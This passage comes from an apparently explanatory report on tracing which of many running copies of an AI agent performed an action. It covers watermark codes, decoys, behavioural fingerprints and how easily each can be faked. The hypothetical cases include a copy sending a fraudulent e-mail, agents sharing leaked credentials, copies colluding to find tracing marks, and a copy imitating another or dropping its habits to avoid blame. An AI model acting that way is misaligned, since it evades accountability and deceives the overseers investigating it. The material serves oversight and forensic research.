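The table applies these formulas to 1,200 copies with a 1% risk of accusing an innocent one. The last two columns are optimistic for small groups, because they use the 4.93% figure throughout. The last column assumes 100 tokens can hold 16 bits, as in Gilani and colleagues' test.

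| Colluding copies | Tardos's original code | Shorter code | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,700 bits | 230 bits | 1,400 tokens |
| 5 | 29,000 bits | 1,400 bits | 9,000 tokens |
| 10 | 117,000 bits | 5,800 bits | 36,000 tokens |

An ordinary e-mail of 175 words has room for fewer than 40 bits, so it can't hold a code that resists even two colluders. Such codes could work for a long report, or for hundreds of messages that investigators already know came from the same group.

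The assumption behind the codes also holds less well for text than for film, because copies can rephrase a sentence more easily than reviewers can reshoot a scene. Rephrasing can damage even the digits on which all the copies agree. Cohen and colleagues use codes that still work when some digits are missing. They prove that their method can trace a text to at least one colluder if enough of it remains close to what the model wrote. The amount needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. A shorter text may still be traceable to the company's model, but not to a particular copy.

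### Decoys and reference numbers

Planting something unique in each run's surroundings is much simpler than marking every word. An operator could put a different false password in the files of each of its 1,200 runs, for an account that has no legitimate use. If anyone tries to log in with one of these passwords, the operator knows which run's files it came from. A random password of 20 letters and digits is practically impossible to guess, so a single attempt is enough to identify the source without statistical analysis.

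A login with a decoy password shows whose files the password came from but not who used it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents shared credentials on a message board, so a decoy from one agent's files could have reached hundreds of others. The decoy would still have identified the run where the leak began. The operator has to replace decoys, like keys, when it forks or restores a run.

Decoys can also be harmless details in each run's instructions, such as a slightly different telephone extension for a department that doesn't exist. A detail like "extension 4821" can survive paraphrasing that would destroy a watermark. Dataset owners use a similar method to check whether a model was trained on their documents. Liu and colleagues describe strings of invisible characters that owners hide in the text and later try to elicit from the model. Copies that can read one another's files could find decoys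 by comparing the files, just as the film reviewers could find marks.

A decoy reveals nothing until someone uses or repeats it, and a copy that sends one fraudulent e-mail may never do either. The company could therefore have its harness print a reference number for the run at the bottom of every message. A customer could read the number out over the phone, and the company would know which transcript to open first. The company would still need to check the number against its records, because an outside attacker could copy or invent one.

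## How long do the clues last, and how easily are they faked?

An operator can give each run a decoy or reference number and decide how long to keep it in place. Nobody controls accidental clues, such as an agent's writing style, pace, order of work or chosen name. These can change suddenly, and another agent may match them by chance or on purpose.

A clue's stability is the chance that it still matches the same source after a given time. Its forgeability depends on how hard it would be for another source to produce it. A name is easy to forge because any agent can write it, while a detail from a private file is harder to forge because the forger first needs access to the file.

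### Distinctive clues can be short-lived

Suppose the company in the e-mail case has lost Monday's logs and can only watch what its 1,200 copies do on Tuesday. It has three clues about the copy that sent the fraudulent e-mail, with invented figures:

| Clue on Monday | Copies that fit on any one day | Chance that the same copy fits on Tuesday | Bits on Monday | Bits on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
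| It was working on a particular order | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,200 | 10.2 | 0 |
| It checked every order number twice | 1 in 100 | 80% | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| It signed off with "Warm regards" | 1 in 4 | 95% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The first clue singled out one copy on Monday, but it is useless on Tuesday. The company assigns orders at random every morning, so the sender is then no more likely than any other copy to have that order. The last column uses the record-linkage formula log₂(*m*/*u*), where *m* is the clue's stability and *u* is the share of other copies that fit.

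Stability also determines how much a mismatch counts. The evidence for a copy drops by 3.9 bits if it doesn't write "Warm regards" on Tuesday, but by only 2.3 bits if it doesn't check order numbers twice. The common sign-off is therefore better for ruling copies out, unless the sender is trying to hide it.

Even a fairly stable habit, with a 90% chance of surviving each day, has only a 48% chance of lasting a week and a 4% chance of lasting a month.

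### How browsers change, and how trackers follow them

The best measurements of how long clues last come from browser fingerprints. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey, reports that 45.52% of the fingerprints in one study had changed in some way after a day, while other devices went several weeks without a change. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that 80% of browsers' fingerprints change within ten days. If every browser had the same 45.52% chance of changing each day, more than 99% would have changed by then. Some browsers must therefore be much more stable than others, so an average is a poor guide to how long any one browser's fingerprint will last.

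A tracker can still follow a browser if each change is small. For example, if a fingerprint matches last week's except for a newer browser version, it probably comes from the same browser after an update. According to *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020), a simple rule for linking fingerprints re-identified about 65% of devices.

In *FP-STALKER*, Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018) built two better programs for linking fingerprints from the same browser, a fast one that uses fixed rules and a more accurate one that adds machine learning. They tested them on 98,598 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers. They could track a browser for 54.48 days on average, and 26% of the browsers for more than 100 days. With only one fingerprint per browser every three days, the average was 51.8 days.

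*A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) measures stability as the average similarity between a browser's consecutive fingerprints taken a given time apart. An operator could measure the habits of its own copies in the same way. But a high score between consecutive observations doesn't mean the first and last are alike. If a copy has 20 recognisable habits and replaces one a day, each day's habits are 95% the same as the day before's, but after 20 days none of the original 20 may be left.

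An investigator can follow these changes by observing the copy every day, but not by observing it once a month. Daily tracking requires linking each day's observations to the previous day's, and one wrong link makes all the later ones wrong too. If each link has a 98% chance of being right, a chain of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no errors.

When a copy forks, both branches match the earlier fingerprint equally well. A linking program that allows only one successor will pick a branch arbitrarily and treat the other as an unrelated copy.

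### What changes an agent's habits

A model update can change every copy's habits at once. *LLMmap* (2024) describes a method that recognises a model from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on matching 22 models to the parent models they came from. It ranked the right parent first for five and among the top three for 11. If the company moves all its copies to a new version on Monday night, a habit may vanish from every one of them, so lacking that habit on Tuesday doesn't rule out any copy.

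The software around a model also affects its fingerprint. LLMmap's developers designed it to work under varied instructions, and *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026), published by the security company Lasso, tests how well it does so inside agents. Siposova put 13 models into three applications: a customer-service chatbot, an e-mail assistant and a research assistant. She then ran LLMmap on each of the 39 combinations in four setups.

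| Setup | Exact model right | At least the family or vendor right |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| An ordinary agent with tools | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| An agent told to reply only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% |
| An agent with restrictive instructions | 17.9% | 48.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The restrictive instructions clearly made a difference, but they included an order not to reveal the model's identity, so they show what a deliberate defence can do. In the last two setups, LLMmap's signs of confidence also stopped separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so an investigator would not have known which matches to trust. The models were old, nearly half were versions of Llama, and Siposova tried only one restrictive prompt, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

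Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness with newer models. LLMmap picked the right model out of 24 between 45% and 57% of the time inside three programming harnesses, much less often than their own method, which examines actions. *AgentTrace* (2026) suggests that one reason is that instructions and assigned personas mask the statistical patterns in a model's wording. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that agent services often return only the action to carry out, leaving no prose to analyse.

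Timing is easy to disturb. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between browser agents' actions, their classifier's accuracy fell sharply. When they retrained it on delayed traces, it recovered most of the lost accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked, which keys they used, and how often they clicked links.

Retraining is much harder for a single copy, because an investigator must already know which of the new traces came from it.

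Long runs probably also change copies' habits because many harnesses replace the older parts of a context with a summary when it gets too long. For example, a copy might check order numbers twice because of a mistake it made that morning. The habit may stop if the summary leaves out the mistake, or become more regular if the summary turns the mistake into a rule.

### Measuring an agent's drift

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures of whether an agent remains the same over time:

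- Identifiability is the share of separately started instances that describe themselves in the same way.
- Continuity is how often an agent correctly uses something from earlier in the session, such as an ID number it received three turns before.
- Consistency is how often it gives compatible answers to differently worded versions of one question.
- Persistence is how similar its account of its identity and goals remains from one session to the next.
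- Recovery is how far it returns to its original state when somebody corrects it after a disturbance.

In the first three experiments, the agents' self-descriptions became less similar to the starting description as the interactions went on. Self-description can therefore change over time as well as be faked.

These measures suit an operator that wants a reliable product, and some of them work against telling copies apart. If all 1,200 support agents give the same name and role, the product scores perfectly on identifiability, but the name is useless for finding one copy. The persistence score divides the distance between consecutive sessions by the largest distance between any two sessions. With only two sessions, these distances are the same, so even a tiny change gives a score near zero. An investigator comparing Monday's copy with Tuesday's would do better to use the distance itself and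 compare it with the usual distance between two different copies.

Recovery has a more direct use. If *d*₀ is the distance between the disturbed state and the original one, and *d*ₖ is the distance that remains after *k* corrections, the score is

1 − *d*ₖ/*d*₀,

or zero if the corrections make things worse. A high score means that a habit can disappear for an hour and come back, so an investigator who samples the copy only during that hour will wrongly exclude it.

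### Hiding one style and imitating another

Rewording a text doesn't always hide its source. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a program to decide whether two conversations were with the same agent, even an agent that wasn't in its training data. Its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each. The program remained useful after another model had paraphrased every reply. On conversations with real suspected scammers, its AUC was 0.87 for telling whether two conversations came from the same account, even though the researchers had removed repeated messages and changed the names.

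These results concern agents with different instructions. White and colleagues define an agent as a model plus its standing instructions, so a thousand support copies count as one agent. The program could help a bank discover that two scams use the same software, but it was not designed to show that they came from the same run.

Actions may be harder to disguise than words. Wang and colleagues told six models to hide or misstate their identity, and in a separate test reformatted the models' final replies. Their method, which mostly uses actions, lost at most about six percentage points of accuracy. A method that compares the models' answers lost 67 points in one harness after the reformatting. But neither test involved a model trying to act like another one, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

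A company could have a financial reason to fake these clues. It could advertise an expensive model, serve a cheaper one, and train the cheaper one to pass customers' checks. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, call their version of this attack GhostPrint. They tried it on three pairs of small models, each pair from the same family, and measured how often the weaker model passed as the stronger one on three tests.

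| Test | Weaker model before training | Weaker model after training | Genuine stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Classifier of writing style | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Statistical comparison of answers | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

The imitation made LLMmap nearly useless for this purpose, though it fooled the statistical comparison much less often. But when the two models came from different families, LLMmap accepted the imitator 0% and 6% of the time, while the style classifier accepted it 95% and 97% of the time. How easily a clue can be faked therefore also depends on the test. Using several tests gives limited protection, because a model trained against all three still passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time.

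The training did not make the weaker models more capable. After learning to pass as a larger Gemma model, the smaller one solved 9% of the problems in a maths test, while the real larger model solved 50%, so a customer could expose the smaller model by asking hard questions. Zhang and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small model with limited retraining can't match a larger one on every possible input. The attack works because customers can ask only a limited number of questions and use fairly weak programs to judge the answers.

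### Copies can imitate one another exactly

Neither of these limits applies to copies. They have the same abilities, so no maths problem is too hard for one copy and easy for another. They also need no training to imitate each other. If copy A receives copy B's complete context, an investigator cannot distinguish A's behaviour from B's, however many questions they ask.

Imitating copy B is as hard for copy A as getting B's context. That may be almost effortless if both copies can read the same memory file, and very hard if B's operator keeps B's files and transcript where other runs can't read them. Often A needs only a small part of the context. To imitate B's habit of checking order numbers twice, for example, A needs only the note that caused it.

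Even without the note, A may learn the habit from examples. As a comparison for GhostPrint, Zhang and colleagues showed weaker models five answers from the stronger model, then had them rewrite their own answers without training. The share that the style classifier accepted rose from 7% to 64% for one pair and from 7% to 23% for another. This should be easier for a copy, since its ordinary style already matches.

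This also means that copies can come to resemble each other unintentionally. A copy that reads another's notes for hours may pick up its phrases and working methods. The resemblance could mislead an investigator as badly as deliberate imitation, and neither copy's transcript would contain a plan to deceive.

| Clue | What can end it | What another copy needs to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Style or ability that comes from the weights | A model update | Nothing |
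| Style that comes from standing instructions | New instructions | The same instructions, which it often has |
| Habit that comes from a private note | Loss of the note | The note, or enough examples of the habit |
| Pace | A busier server or a longer context | A delay, if it is naturally faster |
| Name or self-description | A new session or instruction | The name |
| Private detail | A reset, or a summary that omits it | Access to the detail |

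An agent can even produce another's name by mistake, as one did on the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

### What an imitator can't easily control

A secret distinguishes copies as long as only one of them knows it. The hotel could ask Tuesday's agent about something it discussed only with Monday's agent. If there are a thousand plausible answers, a copy without Monday's context has about a 0.1% chance of guessing the right one. The question stops working once another copy sees the answer, and a copy restored from Monday night's saved state already knows it. Similarly, a private key no longer distinguishes copies once somebody steals or clones it.

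A fast copy can imitate a slow copy's timing by waiting, but a slow copy can't produce text faster than its server computes it. Suppose A's server generates at most 50 tokens a second and B's generates 150. A 300-token reply then takes A at least six seconds and B two. If the reply arrived three seconds after a customer's question, A could not have written it in response. An investigator should still check whether A could have prepared the reply in advance or obtained it from another copy.

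Records kept outside the copies are usually the strongest protection against faking. Copy A can imitate copy B's wording in an email, but the mail service records the network address and credential A used. To make that record point to B, A would have to work from B's container and obtain B's credential. The record is good evidence only if the company had kept A away from B's container, B's credential and the log.

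### How much can an imitable clue prove?

A rare habit looks like strong evidence, but the possibility of imitation sets a limit on its strength. Suppose the company has narrowed the sender to A or B, and the e-mail shows a habit of B's. B shows this habit with probability *m*, and A would show it by coincidence with probability *u*. Let *a* be the chance that A, if it sent the e-mail, was imitating B, and assume that it would do so perfectly. The habit is then

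*m* / ((1 − *a*)*u* + *am*)

times as likely if B sent the e-mail as if A did.

If *m* is 0.9, *u* is 0.001 and imitation is impossible, the habit favours B by 900 to 1. If the chance of imitation, *a*, is 5%, the habit favours B by only about 20 to 1. A rarer habit would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*a*, which is 20. Finding a second rare habit of B's doesn't help much either, since a copy that imitated one would probably have imitated both.

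A much less distinctive clue can help more if A could not have faked it. Suppose the mail service's record is ten times more likely if B sent the e-mail than if A did, and A had no way to influence it. If A and B were equally likely at first, the habit and the record together favour B by about 200 to 1, a 99.5% probability that B sent it. With the habit alone, the probability is about 95%, so the company would accuse the wrong copy in about 1 in 20 such cases.

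The hardest number to find is *a*, because none of these studies measured how often copies imitate one another. The chance will depend on what the copies can read and whether either has a reason to deceive. An access log can reduce the uncertainty. If it shows that A never opened B's notes or messages, imitation becomes much less likely and the habit regains most of its value as evidence. If it shows that A read them an hour before the e-mail, the company should give the habit little weight.

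A clue that can be faked can still rule out a copy that could not have produced it. For example, the e-mail might mention a delivery delay that entered the database at 14:05. A copy that last read the database at 13:50, and had no other way to learn of the delay, did not write that e-mail. If the e-mail merely lacks a copy's usual habits, that is much weaker evidence that the copy didn't write it, because a copy that wanted to avoid blame could stop doing what it usually does.

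Style and habits also help the investigator decide where to look first. If B's habits match the e-mail best, she can open B's transcript before the other 1,199 and search for the action that sent the e-mail. If the lead is false, she loses a few minutes, provided she goes on to the next copy when she doesn't find the action.
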